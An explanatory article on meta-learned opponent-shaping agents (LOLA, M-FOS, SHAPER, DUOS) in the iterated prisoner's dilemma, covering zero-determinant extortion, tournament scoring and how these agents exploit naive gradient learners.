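# How meta-learned opponent shapers fare against naive learners, gradient-based shapers and copies of themselves

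## What a meta-learned shaper is and what it can do to another learner

Opponent shaping is a branch of multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents in a shared environment. The other agents are usually learning too, so an agent's behaviour in one game affects how they behave in the next. A shaper chooses its policy (the rule that gives the probability of each move) partly to influence what the other agent learns.

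In general-sum games, where one player's gain need not be the other's loss, agents that each pursue their own reward and treat everyone else as a fixed part of the environment often reach an outcome that is bad for all of them. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) showed that two agents could escape this outcome if each calculated how its own policy would alter the other's next learning step, a method known as LOLA. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, an agent that learns from experience instead of making this calculation. It plays through an opponent's whole learning process many thousands of times and adjusts itself towards whatever earned the most reward over the full process. M-FOS and its successors are meta-learned shapers. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee,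 Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that meta-learns the rule by which the agent updates its policy, whereas M-FOS learns to output the policies themselves.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Most of the evidence on these agents comes from one small game. In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect. Lu and colleagues use the same payoffs as Foerster and colleagues, with the row player's payoff first:

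| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting raises a player's own payoff by exactly 1, whatever the other does, and lowers the other's by exactly 2. In a single round both players therefore defect, and both get −2 when they could have had −1. The same arithmetic gives a formula that converts cooperation rates into scores, where a cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which a player cooperates:

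average payoff = −2 + 2 × (the other's cooperation rate) − (own cooperation rate)

In the iterated game, the same two players play repeatedly and can respond to earlier rounds. The papers mostly restrict them to memory-one policies, which depend only on the previous round. Five probabilities fully specify such a policy: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance after each of the four possible outcomes (both cooperated, only the opponent defected, only the player defected, both defected). The restriction is less limiting than it may seem. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player with a longer memory gains no advantage over a memory-one player, because some memory-one strategy would have produced the same scores.

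Memory-one policies also make it possible to calculate each player's expected payoff exactly from the two players' ten probabilities, without simulating play. Foerster and colleagues use a discounted average, in which a payoff one round later counts 0.96 times as much. Because the payoffs can be calculated exactly, many later papers can run their learners on exact gradients.

The best-known memory-one policy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Its cooperation probabilities, in the order above, are 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. Each time a partner cooperates with tit-for-tat, the partner's payoff falls by 1 now and rises by 2 in the next round, so a partner with enough rounds ahead does best by always cooperating. Two tit-for-tat players earn −1 each. Two players who always defect earn −2 each, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Both pairs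 of strategies are therefore Nash equilibria of the iterated game, and how the players learn determines which equilibrium they reach.

### The naive learner and LOLA

Call the players X and Y. Let $x$ and $y$ stand for their policy parameters, five numbers each, which a logistic function turns into probabilities, and let $V_X(x,y)$ and $V_Y(x,y)$ be their average payoffs when they play those policies. After each inner episode (one play of the iterated game, from opening round to end) a naive learner in Y's seat updates by

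$$y \leftarrow y + \eta\,\nabla_y V_Y(x,y)$$

The gradient $\nabla_y V_Y$ is the direction in which a small change in $y$ raises Y's payoff fastest, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The update holds $x$ constant, so it does not account for the fact that X will also change, or that X's change may depend on what Y does.

Two such learners nearly always end up defecting. The moves of a randomly drawn policy hardly depend on the other player's, so cooperating with it lowers a player's payoff by 1 and brings little in return. Both gradients therefore point towards defection, and following them leaves even less reciprocity for either player to respond to. Foerster and colleagues ran this pairing 50 times with exact gradients and measured an average payoff of −1.98.

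LOLA changes the quantity that X tries to increase. X takes as its objective the payoff it will get after Y has made one naive step, $V_X(x, y+\Delta y)$ with $\Delta y = \eta\,\nabla_y V_Y(x,y)$. Since $\Delta y$ depends on $x$, X can differentiate through it. For small steps the result is

$$x \leftarrow x + \delta\,\nabla_x V_X(x,y) + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_y V_X(x,y)\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_x\nabla_y V_Y(x,y)$$

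where $\delta$ is X's own step size. The first two terms are the naive update. The extra term multiplies two things: how much X's payoff would change if Y's parameters moved, and how much the direction of Y's learning would change if X's parameters moved. It pushes X towards policies that make Y learn things that are good for X.

X gets a higher return if Y cooperates more often after a round of mutual cooperation. If X becomes less likely to cooperate after Y has defected, defection gives Y a lower return, and Y's gradient shifts towards cooperation. The extra term in X's update takes this shift into account, so it can favour punishing defection even when punishment brings X no immediate gain. When both players use the rule, each makes cooperation worth learning for the other. Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents with exact gradients had an average return of −1.06 and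 played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 20.8% for pairs of naive learners.

The rule requires X to know Y's payoffs, learning rule and parameters, or at least an estimate of the parameters fitted to Y's past moves. Lu and colleagues add three objections. LOLA looks only a step or so ahead. It assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, which is false when the opponent is another LOLA agent. It also relies on second-order derivatives, which become noisy and make learning unstable when an agent has to estimate them from sampled play. The method Lu and colleagues propose is meant to avoid all three problems.

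### The meta-game and the M-FOS training loop

Lu and colleagues treat the learning process as a meta-game one level above the prisoner's dilemma. Each step of the meta-game is a full episode of that game.

- The state is the pair of policies, $x_t$ and $y_t$, that the two players used in the last inner episode.
- The shaper's move is its policy for the next inner episode, $x_{t+1}$.
- The reward is the shaper's payoff in that episode.
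- The horizon is the length of the meta-episode, the full sequence of inner episodes and updates between the two players. In the matrix games it is 100 inner episodes.

The opponent's learning rule determines how $y_t$ turns into $y_{t+1}$ in response to the shaper's play. The shaper aims to maximise its total payoff over the meta-episode, so a policy that gets a low payoff in episode 5 can be worth playing if it makes the opponent more cooperative for the 95 episodes that follow.

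M-FOS has a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 256 units, that takes the ten numbers of the state and outputs a distribution over the shaper's next policy. Call the network's weights $\theta$. Training runs like this:

1. Draw starting policies for both players at random.
2. Play an inner episode, which in the matrix games means computing both players' exact payoffs for the current pair of policies.
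3. Let the opponent update by its own rule. A naive learner takes one gradient step against the policy it has just faced. At the same point the network outputs the shaper's next policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the meta-episode is over. The shaper's policy has by then changed about a hundred times, but $\theta$ has not changed at all.
5. Adjust $\theta$ so as to raise the total payoff, then return to step 1 with fresh starting policies.

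The outer optimiser carries out step 5. Lu and colleagues tried both PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, with a batch size of 4,096, and a genetic algorithm with a population of 2,048. For each pairing they report the better of the two results, which matters when interpreting their scores.

Neither optimiser needs a derivative of the opponent's update. The basic policy gradient, which PPO refines, shows why:

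$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,y_t)\; G_{t+1}\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected total payoff, $\pi_\theta$ is the distribution that the network outputs, and $G_{t+1}$ is the sum of the shaper's payoffs from episode $t+1$ onwards. Following this gradient makes a policy choice more likely if the episodes after it went well. The opponent's update affects which episodes follow, and therefore $G$, but the formula for that update does not contain $\theta$, so the opponent's part drops out when we differentiate the probability of the whole sequence with respect to $\theta$. The genetic algorithm is simpler. It makes randomly altered copies of the weights, runs each copy through complete meta-episodes and keeps the one with the highest total payoff.

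The opponent can use any learning rule, including one that no one can differentiate or write down. But the shaper has to train on a very large number of complete learning histories, and what it learns is fitted to the opponents in them. Lu and colleagues can also use a long horizon. LOLA would have to differentiate through a chain of 100 updates to look as far ahead.

M-FOS is "model-free" only in the sense that it needs no model of how the opponent learns. In the matrix games, as Lee and colleagues point out, it does observe the opponent's policy, which is a lot of access and does not scale to opponents with large neural networks. For the Coin Game, in which two players collect coloured coins on a small grid and hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, Lu and colleagues gave the shaper records of past play instead of the opponent's parameters. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes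 a later design, SHAPER, as a single recurrent network, meaning one with an internal memory, which carries over from one inner episode to the next. The network plays the game and adapts its play in the same process.

Meta-learned shaping depends on the opponent's learning rule staying constant. As Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) state in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, the meta-game is then an ordinary single-agent problem, and standard reinforcement learning applies. The condition fails when the opponent is a second shaper whose weights are also being trained, as in meta-self-play, and the instability that naive learners suffer in the prisoner's dilemma can then return in the meta-game.

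### Zero-determinant extortion

What would a good shaper do to an opponent that simply climbs its own payoff gradient? Press and Dyson had answered a version of this question ten years before M-FOS. They proved that a player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma can choose a fixed memory-one strategy that forces a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever strategy the other player uses. In the extortionate version, X forces

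$$s_X - P = \chi\,(s_Y - P)$$

where $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the two average payoffs, $P$ is the mutual-defection payoff (here −2), and $\chi$, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. X's surplus over mutual defection is always $\chi$ times Y's.

With the payoffs above and $\chi = 3$, X can do this by cooperating with probability 5/7 if Y cooperated in the last round and defecting if Y defected. This is tit-for-tat, except that X also defects with probability 2/7 after Y cooperates. Each time Y cooperates, Y loses 1 and gets back 2 with probability 5/7, for an average net gain of 3/7. X receives 2 and gives up 1 with probability 5/7, for an average net gain of 9/7. X's average gain is therefore three times Y's, however often and in whatever pattern Y cooperates. If Y always cooperates, X averages −2 + 9/7, or about −0.71, and Y averages −2 + 3/7, or about −1.57. X does better than under mutual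 cooperation and Y does worse, though Y still does better than under mutual defection.

Press and Dyson's theorem covers any payoffs. Once the two strategies are fixed, play settles into a steady pattern in which each of the four outcomes occurs with some frequency. Press and Dyson showed that the long-run average of any quantity that depends on a round's outcome is proportional to a determinant, a number computed from a four-by-four table. One column of that table depends only on X's probabilities, $(p_1-1,\ p_2-1,\ p_3,\ p_4)$, and another lists the quantity's value for each outcome. X can therefore choose a weighted combination of the two payoffs plus a constant, and set its probabilities so that the two columns match. A table with two matching columns has determinant zero, which is why these are called zero-determinant strategies. The chosen combination then averages to zero against every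 possible Y, and this is the linear relation. X's probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, which limits the relations it can enforce. X can hold Y's score at any value between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, but cannot fix its own score. If $\chi$ is 1, the relation is fair, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce it.

Y gains by cooperating because the relation ties the two scores together. In the example, Y's average score is −2 + 3/7 × (Y's cooperation rate), which rises steadily from −2 to −1.57. A learner that starts from pure defection therefore improves its score each time it cooperates a little more, and it ends up giving X the highest score X can get with this strategy. Press and Dyson tested this with an extortion factor of 5 and the more conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They let Y climb its gradient in ten differently weighted ways, and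 Y reached full cooperation every time. They did not prove that this always happens, but a larger number of runs gave the same result.

Y gains less from cooperating as X reciprocates less often, and gains nothing once X reciprocates only half the time. A fixed extortionate strategy in this game can therefore approach an average payoff of at most −0.5.

Extortion can also work on people, who do not learn by gradient ascent. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments that paired human subjects with computer players. Extortion earned more than a generous strategy of the same family when the game was long enough and the subjects knew they faced a machine, and more than half of the extortionate players finished above the mutual-cooperation payoff.

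Press and Dyson identified one way for the victim to escape extortion. A player who believes that the extortioner can change its strategy may refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' payoffs, until the extortioner offers better terms. A naive learner cannot do this, since its update treats the other player as fixed. A second meta-learned shaper might be able to, because it is trained to maximize its reward over the whole meta-episode.

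M-FOS learned extortion without having it built in. Lu and colleagues trained it against an opponent that could see its next policy and play the best response, and its policy came close to a zero-determinant strategy. As far as they knew, no learning algorithm had found one before. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this and LOLA's discovery of tit-for-tat as spontaneous rediscoveries of strategies that game theorists already knew.

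### Four outcomes

A match between a shaper and another learner can end in many places, but four patterns recur in the results.

| Outcome | Shaper's average payoff | Other's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | about −1 | about −1 |
| Mutual defection | about −2 | about −2 |
| Extortion | above −1 once the other cooperates fully (−0.71 for χ = 3) | between −2 and −1 (−1.57 for χ = 3) |
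| Exploitation below the mutual-defection payoff | above −2 | below −2 |

The outcome in the last row, where the learner averages less than −2, takes more than a fixed extortionate strategy. Such a strategy keeps the two players' margins above −2 in a fixed positive ratio, and since their payoffs never total less than −4, the total when both defect, neither score can fall below −2. A learner can guarantee itself at least −2 by always defecting, so one that averages less has done worse than if it had ignored the shaper. By the scoring formula, it must also have cooperated more than twice as often as the shaper did. To bring this about, the shaper has to change its policy between inner episodes, rewarding cooperation until the learner has moved towards it and then defecting before the learner's next few gradient steps can catch up. M-FOS pushes naive learners below −2 in this way, by a modest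 but clear margin.

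## Setting up the match and choosing what to measure

Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 in Lu and colleagues' experiments and 3.88 in a tournament that Lee and colleagues ran in 2026. These results are nearly the same on a common payoff scale, but most published scores differ in more than their units. To compare them, a reader has to find out whether the shaper had trained against that opponent, what each player could see, how long the match lasted and what the score measures. Anyone setting up a new match has to decide the same things.

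### Familiar and unfamiliar opponents

Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately for every pairing, so the network that played LOLA had already trained against LOLA. They also kept the better of two outer optimisers for each pairing. Their scores are therefore best read as estimates of how much M-FOS can get from an opponent after long practice against it.

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) introduced SHAPER in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* and tested it a little differently. They trained it against naive learners until its results settled, froze its weights and then matched it with naive learners that had fresh starting policies. They also matched shapers with each other after training them only against naive learners. Neither shaper updated its weights during these matches, although a network with memory could still change its play as the match went on.

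Most pairings in the 2026 tournament are first meetings of this kind. Lee and colleagues trained their M-FOS and SHAPER entrants only on naive learners, so M-FOS had never played a LOLA agent before it met one in the tournament. Training a shaper against an opponent shows whether it can exploit that opponent at all, while a first meeting shows how it behaves against an opponent it wasn't trained on. The first meeting is closer to what would happen if different people built the two agents.

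The term "naive learner" can mean different opponents. The tournament's naive learner takes one exact gradient step after each match, with a step size of 25 on the average payoff. M-FOS had trained on this learner. Lee and colleagues' entry, DUOS, had trained on slower ones, with step sizes between 1 and 10. SHAPER had trained on learners that make several small updates per match. These differences matter to a shaper that has to time its defections to the learner's speed.

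### What each player can see

The tournament's entrants had very different access to their opponents. The table covers the nine that played the prisoner's dilemma.

| Entrant | What it is | What it sees of the opponent | Has the opponent's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | Meta-learned shaper | Exact policy, after each match | No |
| M-FOS-H | M-FOS variant that works from past play | Moves in the last match | No |
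| SHAPER | Meta-learned shaper with one recurrent network | Every move of the meta-episode | No |
| COALA-PG* | Lee and colleagues' rebuild of the shaper in Meulemans and colleagues | Every move of the meta-episode | No |
| DUOS | Meta-learned update rule | Moves in the last match | No |
| LOLA-OM | LOLA with an estimated opponent | Moves in the last match | Yes |
| POLA-OM* | A refinement of LOLA, with an estimated opponent | Moves in the last match | Yes |
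| Reciprocator | Shaper that adds a reward tied to the opponent's returns | Exact policy, plus practice matches | Yes |
| Naive learner | Exact gradient ascent on its own payoff | Exact policy, after each match | No |

LOLA-OM and POLA-OM* keep LOLA's assumption that the opponent is a naive learner. Reciprocator plays 2,048 practice matches against the opponent's current policy before each update, and none of them count towards its score. The naive learner needs the opponent's exact policy to calculate its gradient, so it has more information about its opponent than several of the shapers do. When M-FOS does better than LOLA-OM, part of the gap may come from M-FOS having direct access to the opponent's policy, which LOLA-OM has to estimate from 20 rounds of play.

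When play is sampled, a learner usually updates on a batch of parallel games, so a shaper that sees only one of them sees a small part of the data behind the update. Khan and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the shaper's memory across the batch.

The organiser also has to decide whether to tell a shaper who it is playing. Meulemans and colleagues did not, so their agents had to work out from the other player's moves whether they faced a naive learner or another shaper. This is harder than playing an opponent whose type never changes.

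### How long the match lasts and which part of it counts

Khan and colleagues used meta-episodes of 100 inner episodes in the prisoner's dilemma, as Lu and colleagues did, but sampled 100 rounds in each inner episode instead of calculating exact payoffs. The tournament's meta-episodes had 50 matches, or inner episodes, of 20 rounds each. A shorter meta-episode leaves the shaper less time to recover what it gave up early on. In the tournament's Coin Game, the meta-episode had 16 episodes, while the original work on Reciprocator found that its shaping began to show after about 25. Lee and colleagues flag Reciprocator's Coin Game score for this reason.

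The length of the meta-episode can change the ranking too. Lee and colleagues tested DUOS before its final stage of training in the same field of prisoner's dilemma entrants. It ranked third when they stopped the meta-episode after 10 matches and first when they stopped it after 50.

An average over the whole meta-episode includes the opening matches, when the shaper is still steering the learner, so it can differ from a score taken at the end. Against a naive learner, DUOS averaged 3.96 per round over all 50 matches and 4.39 in the last one. The choice of measure matters more when the shaper exploits the learner mainly at the end. Meulemans and colleagues observed agents that first brought naive learners to a low rate of defection and then exploited them late in the meta-episode. Lu and colleagues report averages over the full meta-episode, as do Lee and colleagues. Khan and colleagues report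 a "converged reward per step", which suggests a settled value, so their scores for SHAPER may not be directly comparable with the others.

Whether payoffs are summarized by the mean or the median across runs can also change the result. In Khan and colleagues' Coin Game experiments, over 100 random seeds, naive learners facing SHAPER had a mean payoff of −3.35 per episode but a median of −1.73. A minority of very bad runs accounts for much of the average loss.

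### Putting scores on one scale

The three sets of payoffs below all define a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Cooperates, other defects | Both defect | Both cooperate | Defects, other cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Meulemans and colleagues | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Lee and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The simplest way to compare scores is to place each one between its own game's mutual-defection payoff $P$ and mutual-cooperation payoff $R$:

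$$\text{placed score} = \frac{s - P}{R - P}$$

Scores are compared on a common scale where 0 is mutual defection and 1 is mutual cooperation. Lu and colleagues' scores need 2 added to fit this scale. Meulemans and colleagues use the same payoffs with 2 already added, so their scores need no change. Tournament scores need 1 subtracted and the result halved. On this scale, the two M-FOS scores against naive learners are 1.49 and 1.44.

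The same conversion shows that M-FOS can score much lower against an unfamiliar opponent. Its placed score is 1.27 against LOLA in Lu and colleagues' experiments, where it had trained against LOLA, and 0.33 against LOLA-OM in the tournament, where it had not trained against its opponent. Other differences between the two set-ups, such as LOLA-OM's use of an estimated model of its opponent, may account for some of the drop.

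The two games differ even when we use placed scores, because the tournament's payoffs are not a linear rescaling of the older ones. Doubling Lu and colleagues' payoffs and adding 5 gives the tournament's values for mutual defection (1), mutual cooperation (3) and successful exploitation (5), but it gives −1 instead of 0 for cooperating with a defector. An exploited player therefore loses less in the tournament, where its placed score for a single round is −0.5, compared with −1 in the older game.

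Exploitation can also go further in the tournament before the victim would do better by always defecting. Suppose the other player always cooperates and the shaper cooperates with probability $q$. In the tournament's game the victim earns $3q$, which stays above 1 as long as $q$ is more than 1/3, so the shaper's payoff of $5 - 2q$ can approach 4.33, a placed score of 1.67. The corresponding limit in Lu and colleagues' game is −0.5, or 1.5 when placed. Scores compare fairly well across the two games between 0 and 1, but only roughly outside that range.

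Cooperation rates need more care as well. In the older game the two players' cooperation rates are enough to determine both average payoffs. With the tournament's payoffs, defection gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector, and the formula needs a third quantity:

average payoff = 1 + 4 × (the other's cooperation rate) − (own cooperation rate) − (share of rounds in which both cooperate)

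Under the newer payoffs, two players who each cooperate half the time average 2.5 if they take turns exploiting each other, and 2 if they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In Lu and colleagues' game, both patterns average −1.5. A report on a match with the newer payoffs should therefore give the frequencies of all four outcomes, or both players' payoffs, alongside any cooperation rate.

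### How the 2026 tournament keeps score

Lee and colleagues held a separate tournament for each of five games: the prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game, matching pennies, Chicken and Stag Hunt. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In Chicken, each player can swerve or drive straight, and a head-on crash is the worst result. In Stag Hunt, cooperation pays best, but only if both players choose it. In the four matrix games, each meta-episode consisted of 50 matches of 20 rounds. They trained the meta-learned entrants from several random seeds, three for SHAPER and five for the others, and ran 128 meta-episodes for each combination of seeds.

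An entrant's score in a game is its own average payoff per round. Every opponent counts equally, and matches against copies do not count. To combine the games, Lee and colleagues rescale each score by the best and worst in the field:

$$n = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

The best entrant in a game always gets 1 and the worst gets 0, however much they cooperated. DUOS got 1.000 in the prisoner's dilemma with an average payoff of 2.18. That is a placed score of 0.59, only a little past halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

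The rescaled score also depends on which other methods take part. Lee and colleagues added SHAPER to the Chicken tournament after they had computed the first scores. The naive learner's own average fell from 1.64 to 1.53, but its rescaled score rose from 0.20 to 0.87 and its rank from fourth to second, because SHAPER had lowered the others' averages more. DUOS dropped from first to third. Averaged across the five games, DUOS ranks first, but only among DUOS, SHAPER, M-FOS and the naive learner, the four methods that played all five.

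DUOS has two networks. One is an ordinary policy that plays the game. The other is a recurrent network with fixed weights, which reads a summary of each match (how often each situation came up, what the opponent did in it and what DUOS earned) and outputs a change to each of the policy's five cooperation probabilities. Lee and colleagues trained this second network to maximise DUOS's payoff over meta-episodes of 100 matches. DUOS first trained against copies of itself, naive learners and two fixed strategies, one that nearly always cooperates and one that nearly always defects. Six more rounds of training added opponents built to exploit it.

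In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS earned more than its opponent in only two of its eight pairings, against the naive learner and Reciprocator. M-FOS earned more than its opponent in all eight but came fourth, with an average of 1.91. An entrant's score is what it earns, regardless of what its opponent earns, and M-FOS won several of its matches close to mutual defection, such as its 1.05 to 1.04 win over M-FOS-H. DUOS lost to M-FOS-H by 1.83 to 2.09 but earned much more from that match than M-FOS did. DUOS lost its matches by only 0.02 to 0.27 per round, and it earned 3.96 against the naive learner. Lee and colleagues compare this with the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which tit-for-tat had the highest total without outscoring any single opponent.

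Both measures are valid. The margin shows who exploited whom, an agent's own payoff shows how well it served its owner, and the sum of the two payoffs shows how much value the pair wasted. Anyone claiming that one shaper "beats" another should specify which measure they mean.

The tournament is reported in a preprint by Lee and colleagues, who built the winning entry, DUOS, and chose the payoffs, the match length and the entrants. DUOS trained on 20-round matches, the same length as the tournament's, while COALA-PG*, which came last, trained on 10-round matches. However, DUOS had less information than several of its rivals, and Lee and colleagues set the pass marks for nearly all their checks of the rival methods before running them. The individual match results are the most useful part of the tournament because they do not depend on the overall ranking.

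### Telling shaping apart from a good fixed strategy

A high score against a learner does not prove that the shaper steered it, because a fixed strategy such as tit-for-tat or an extortionate one can also lead a naive learner to cooperate. Lee and colleagues tested for this with a frozen-policy control. They froze the policy that DUOS had reached in match 50 and let the same naive learner, with the same starting policy, learn against it from the first match.

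| Against a naive learner | DUOS changing its policy | DUOS's final policy, frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner's cooperation rate, last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's payoff per round, last match | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| Naive learner's payoff per round, whole meta-episode | 0.90 | 1.15 |

DUOS's final policy mostly defects, and a naive learner that faces only that policy learns to defect too. The naive learner's high rate of cooperation must therefore have come from the policies that DUOS played earlier. In the real last match, DUOS cooperated in only 16.4% of rounds. At those cooperation rates, the naive learner earned about 0.56, while always defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1.

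The control freezes only the last policy, so it doesn't rule out that one of the earlier policies would have been enough to produce cooperation on its own. Freezing the policy from each match in turn would settle that. Replaying the whole sequence of policies to a different naive learner would show whether DUOS reacts to its opponent or follows a routine that works on most opponents.

The same kind of test can also give the opposite result. Meulemans and colleagues trained a pair of LOLA agents that looked 20 steps ahead, froze one of the resulting policies and let a new naive learner train against it. The frozen policy extorted the learner.

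Khan and colleagues instead froze the naive learner after two inner episodes, so the best reply from then on was to exploit its fixed policy. SHAPER averaged −0.8 and the learner −2.0. A version of SHAPER whose memory they wiped between episodes averaged −1.25 and the learner −1.75, so keeping the memory helped SHAPER detect that the learner had stopped updating.

They added one more control for games like the Coin Game, where an experienced player can win just by being faster. They found that a trained agent could collect every coin before a beginner reached any, which left the beginner nothing to learn from. As a baseline, they let new learners train against a naive learner that had already finished training. The pretrained learner averaged 0.70 per episode, compared with 4.63 for SHAPER, so experience alone does not explain SHAPER's advantage.

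## Against a naive learner

Meta-learned shapers exploit naive learners, and this pairing has the most evidence. Lu and colleagues ran M-FOS against a naive learner for 100 inner episodes of the prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round and the learner averaged −2.14. Two naive learners average −1.98 against each other, so the learner did worse against M-FOS than it would have against a copy of itself. Lee and colleagues later retrained M-FOS from two seeds with the same payoffs and got almost the same scores, with −0.48 and −0.47 for M-FOS and −2.17 and −2.18 for the learner.

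### Who pays for the shaper's gain

With these payoffs, the two average scores determine both players' cooperation rates. Let $u$ be the shaper's average payoff plus 2, and $v$ the learner's average payoff plus 2. Solving the scoring formula for both players gives

$$\text{shaper's cooperation rate} = \frac{u+2v}{3}, \qquad \text{learner's cooperation rate} = \frac{2u+v}{3}$$

The table applies this to every opponent that Lu and colleagues matched with the naive learner. M-MAML, their own baseline, meta-learns only a starting policy and then follows its own payoff gradient, as a naive learner does.

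| Opponent of the naive learner | Its payoff | Learner's payoff | Sum | Its cooperation rate | Learner's cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, trained with PPO | −0.51 | −2.14 | −2.65 | 40% | 95% |
| M-FOS, trained with a genetic algorithm | −0.745 | −1.69 | −2.435 | 63% | 94% |
| M-MAML | −1.25 | −1.28 | −2.53 | 73% | 74% |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 | −2.82 | 55% | 63% |
| Another naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 | −3.96 | 2% | 2% |

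Against M-FOS trained with PPO, the learner cooperates in 95% of rounds and M-FOS in 40%. Their combined score is −2.65, compared with −2 for two players who always cooperate. Relative to mutual cooperation, M-FOS gains 0.49 and the learner loses 1.14, which equals M-FOS's gain plus the 0.65 drop in the combined score. Relative to mutual defection, the combined score is 1.35 higher, but M-FOS gains 1.49 and the learner loses 0.14, a loss it could have avoided by always defecting.

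LOLA did much worse than M-FOS here, although it has the learner's exact update rule. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because LOLA looks only one step ahead. M-MAML mostly learned to start close to tit-for-tat, then took ordinary gradient steps. It earned slightly more than LOLA and left the learner better off. Only M-FOS scored above −1, the payoff for mutual cooperation.

### How the learner ends up below mutual defection

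Lu and colleagues plotted, at several points in one meta-episode, all the payoffs that the learner could reach against M-FOS's current policy. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner is cooperative enough. It then alternates between a policy that resembles extortion and one that defects, and the learner's policy swings in response.

The payoffs explain why tit-for-tat comes first. Each cooperative move earns the learner a net 1 against tit-for-tat, compared with 3/7 against an extortionate strategy with a factor of 3. The learner's gradient towards cooperation is therefore steeper against tit-for-tat, and it learns to cooperate in fewer episodes. M-FOS has little to gain from extortion until the learner cooperates often.

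The defecting phase works because the learner takes only one gradient step per episode, which Lu and colleagues note is not enough to reach the optimal response. Suppose that the learner cooperates with probability 0.95 whatever happened in the previous round, and that M-FOS defects for an entire episode. M-FOS then averages −0.10 and the learner −2.95. The learner's gradient points towards defection, but the logistic function that produces its probabilities has a slope of $p(1-p)$, which is only 0.0475 when $p$ is 0.95. With this learner's step size of 25, one update lowers its cooperation rate only to about 88%.

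A second defecting episode hurts the shaper much more, because the learner's probabilities have by then moved to where the logistic function is steeper, and the next update cuts its cooperation rate to about 62%. M-FOS does better if it defects briefly, then rewards cooperation until the learner recovers before defecting again. Lu and colleagues observed this alternation.

No fixed extortionate strategy could push the learner below −2 in this way. M-FOS can time its switches well because the two policies it observes after each episode fully determine the learner's next policy.

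### An opponent that replies perfectly

To check that the learner's slowness was responsible, Lu and colleagues used the look-ahead best-responder against which M-FOS discovered extortion. Before each episode, this opponent runs a thousand steps of gradient ascent against M-FOS's next policy. M-FOS gains nothing by suddenly switching to defection because the opponent has already adjusted to it.

M-FOS still averaged −0.71. Under its policy, the two players' possible payoffs lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, which is characteristic of zero-determinant extortion. An extortion factor of 3 gives this score against a partner who always cooperates. Lu and colleagues don't report the responder's score, but if it cooperated in every round, it averaged about −1.58.

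On that assumption, the learner's lag is worth 0.20 per round to M-FOS, the difference between −0.71 and −0.51. It costs the learner 0.56.

M-FOS did not reach the −0.5 that a fixed extortionate strategy can approach in this game. One possible reason is that, near that limit, cooperation gives the responder so little more reward than defection that a thousand gradient steps may not be enough for it to learn full cooperation.

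A fixed shaping policy would face the same ceiling against a learner that eventually finds the best reply to it. Lee and colleagues describe one such method, the Good Shepherd by Balaguer and colleagues, which optimises a policy to shape learners and stops learning once deployed. Such a policy cannot time its defections to the learner's progress unless it carries memory between episodes.

### PPO and the genetic algorithm

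The learner averaged below −2 against the version of M-FOS trained with PPO. When M-FOS was trained with the genetic algorithm, it averaged −0.745 and the learner −1.69. Both versions got the learner to cooperate in about 95% of rounds, but the shaper itself cooperated in 40% of rounds after PPO and 63% after the genetic algorithm. Compared with the genetic algorithm, PPO raised the shaper's average by 0.235 and lowered the learner's by 0.45.

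The shaper trained with the genetic algorithm looks like a plain extortionist. It scores 1.255 above the mutual-defection payoff and the learner scores 0.31 above it, a ratio of about 4. A fixed extortionate strategy with that factor would produce the same two averages against a learner that cooperates 94% of the time, but the averages alone don't prove that the shaper played such a strategy.

PPO learned from batches of 4,096 meta-episodes and the genetic algorithm from batches of 128, so the gap between them may be due as much to sample size as to the type of optimiser. PPO also did better in matching pennies, winning 0.20 per round from the learner compared with 0.13 for the genetic algorithm. Both reached 0.97 in Chicken. Lu and colleagues ran each experiment ten times but report no spread between runs, so the smaller gaps are hard to judge.

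### What seeing the learner's policy is worth

The 2026 tournament matched eight methods against the same naive learner. These are the average payoffs per round, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each player 1.

| Entrant | Its payoff | Learner's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 | 4.86 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 | 4.96 |
| POLA-OM* | 3.75 | 1.26 | 5.01 |
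| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.57 | 5.10 |
| M-FOS-H | 3.13 | 1.83 | 4.96 |
| LOLA-OM | 2.90 | 2.60 | 5.50 |
| COALA-PG* | 2.02 | 1.93 | 3.95 |
| Reciprocator | 1.08 | 1.93 | 3.01 |

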